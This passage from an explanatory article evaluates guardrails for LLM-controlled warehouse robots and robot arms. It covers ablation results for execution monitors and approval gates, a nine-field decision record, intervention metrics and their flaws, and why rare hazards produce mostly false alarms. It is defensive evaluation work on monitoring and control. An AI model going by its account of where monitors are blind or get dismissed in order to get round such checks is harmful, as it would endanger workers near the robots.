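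| System | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Imitation of RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

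The imitation of RoboGuard intercepted the same number of unauthorised actions as the full system because both used the same rules to intercept them. It detected nothing during execution because it had no execution monitor. The comparison supports including such a monitor but provides little evidence of how well a real one would work.

Qin and colleagues set the monitor's sensitivity themselves. When a violation occurs in the simulation, the monitor detects it with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting, for an average of 0.6. The detection rate of 61.3 per cent is therefore largely an input to the experiment. The researchers raise the concern about circularity themselves, and when they varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent. This confirms that the simulation works as intended, but it provides no evidence about real sensors.

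Detection can't explain all of the fall in unsafe continuation from 100 to 22.2 per cent. With the sensitivity at zero, the monitor detected nothing, yet the full system's rate was already down to 79.6 per cent.

The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person was too close, its lowest detection rate for any kind of violation. It checked for people only in the setting designated as shared with them. A real warehouse would need that check everywhere, because people also enter areas where they aren't allowed.

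Another test covered human approval. The system blocked every risky request that lacked approval when the approval step was in place, and allowed them all when the step was absent. The approvals were random signals, so the test shows that the system waits for approval but not whether a tired operator would make the right decision.

### What a decision record contains

After an accident, investigators need to find out which part of this chain failed. Or proposes a record with nine fields for every action the policy proposes. For the warehouse robot it might look like this:

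| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation context | Camera and laser data, with the time of each reading |
| Proposed action | Drive forward at 1.2 metres per second |
| State estimate | In aisle 2, with 1.3 metres of clear floor on the map |
| Evidence about the estimate | Boxes block the view, so the sensors confirm only 0.8 metres |
| Constraints in force | The robot must be able to stop within the confirmed clear floor |
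| Decision | Modify |
| Modification or fallback | Drive at 1 metre per second |
| Timing | Proposed at 0 milliseconds, decided at 12, sent to the motors at 40 |
| Audit trace | Versions of the policy, map and rules, and the rule that led to the change |

If this robot hits a box anyway, investigators can use the record to narrow down the cause. If the box stood 0.6 metres away, the sensors measured the clear floor incorrectly. If it stood 0.8 metres away, the robot should have been able to stop, so investigators would look at the brakes or the reaction time.

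The record has to include actions the guardrail allowed, because a silent failure produces no violation to log. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, the monitor logs each violation with the time, the action and the formula it broke, but its summary only counts the checks it carried out. Storing all the sensor data for every action may be impractical, but a robot can keep the last few minutes and save them permanently after a collision or an emergency stop.

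A log also needs to record the outcome and any human intervention, which Qin and colleagues' log includes but Or's nine fields do not. In the Austin school-bus case, a useful record would contain the car's question, the agent's answer and the images the agent saw. Without the images, nobody could tell whether the agent misread a clear image or was shown an unclear one.

### Four measures of a guardrail

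Or also defines four measures that engineers can calculate from such records if someone independently establishes which proposed actions were safe. Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe actions and 900 safe ones. The guardrail intervenes in 95 of the unsafe actions, 80 of them in time, and in 18 of the safe ones.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action intervention rate | Share of unsafe actions in which the guardrail intervenes | 95% |
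| False block rate | Share of safe actions in which it intervenes | 2% |
| Pre-commit intervention rate | Share of unsafe actions in which it intervenes before the robot is committed to the action | 80% |
| Residual violation score | Average amount by which the resulting actions still exceed their limits | 0 if they all stay within them |

The gap between 95 and 80 per cent represents alarms that were correct but too late. The residual violation score measures how much of a violation remains after an intervention. For example, slowing a robot from 1.2 to 1.1 metres per second counts as an intervention even if the robot had to slow to 0.8 to be safe.

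Or's guardrail has five possible decisions, but the formulas count only modify, block and refer to a person as interventions, and mistakenly leave out fallback. If the guardrail in the example handled 40 of the 95 unsafe actions by switching to a backup controller, its intervention rate would drop from 95 to 55 per cent. Needless switches to the backup wouldn't count as false blocks either, so a guardrail that constantly stopped the robot this way could have a false block rate of zero. Engineers who use these measures should add fallback to the list of interventions.

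The residual violation score can also be wrong, because its formula uses the state estimate. If the map shows 1.3 metres of clear floor but only 0.6 metres are clear, driving at 1.2 metres per second scores zero even though the robot will hit something. In a simulation, evaluators can use the true state instead. They should also report the worst violation, since an average over thousands of harmless actions can hide one severe violation.

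### Why most alarms are false

A guardrail can do well on these measures and still raise mostly false alarms, because hazards are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of hazards with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The table shows the results over 100,000 actions.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 95 | 5 |
| Safe actions | 1,998 | 97,902 |

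Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 1 in 22, are real. If the robot takes one action per second, that is about 75 alarms an hour, and an operator will soon start dismissing them.

Test results can conceal this because researchers often test failure detectors on sets of runs in which about half fail. On such a set, 98 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Better detection would hardly help, because only 1 alarm in 21 would be real even if the monitor caught every hazard. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alarms real.

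Another option is to act only when two such monitors both raise an alarm. If their errors are unrelated, about 40 false alarms remain per 100,000 actions and more than two-thirds of all alarms are real, but the pair misses about 10 hazards instead of 5. Acting when either monitor raises an alarm misses almost no hazards but produces nearly 4,000 false alarms. Both arrangements work less well when the monitors' errors share a cause. For example, glare can trigger false alarms in both monitors or hide a hazard from both.

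The response can vary with the alarm. A robot with two monitors could slow down when one raises an alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and stop or call a person only when both do. *MotorMind* (2026) uses a graded response for robot arms. Its monitor only records minor alerts as evidence for later decisions, while a stop alert cancels the motions in progress. If the arm has picked up the wrong object, for example, a stop alert can prevent the next queued placement.

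A low miss rate is also hard to prove when hazards are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a guardrail misses fewer than 1 per cent of hazards, engineers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If a hazard occurs once in a million actions and the robot takes one action per second, encountering 300 hazards would take more than nine years of continuous operation. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate most hazards, and the measured miss rate depends on how closely these resemble real ones.
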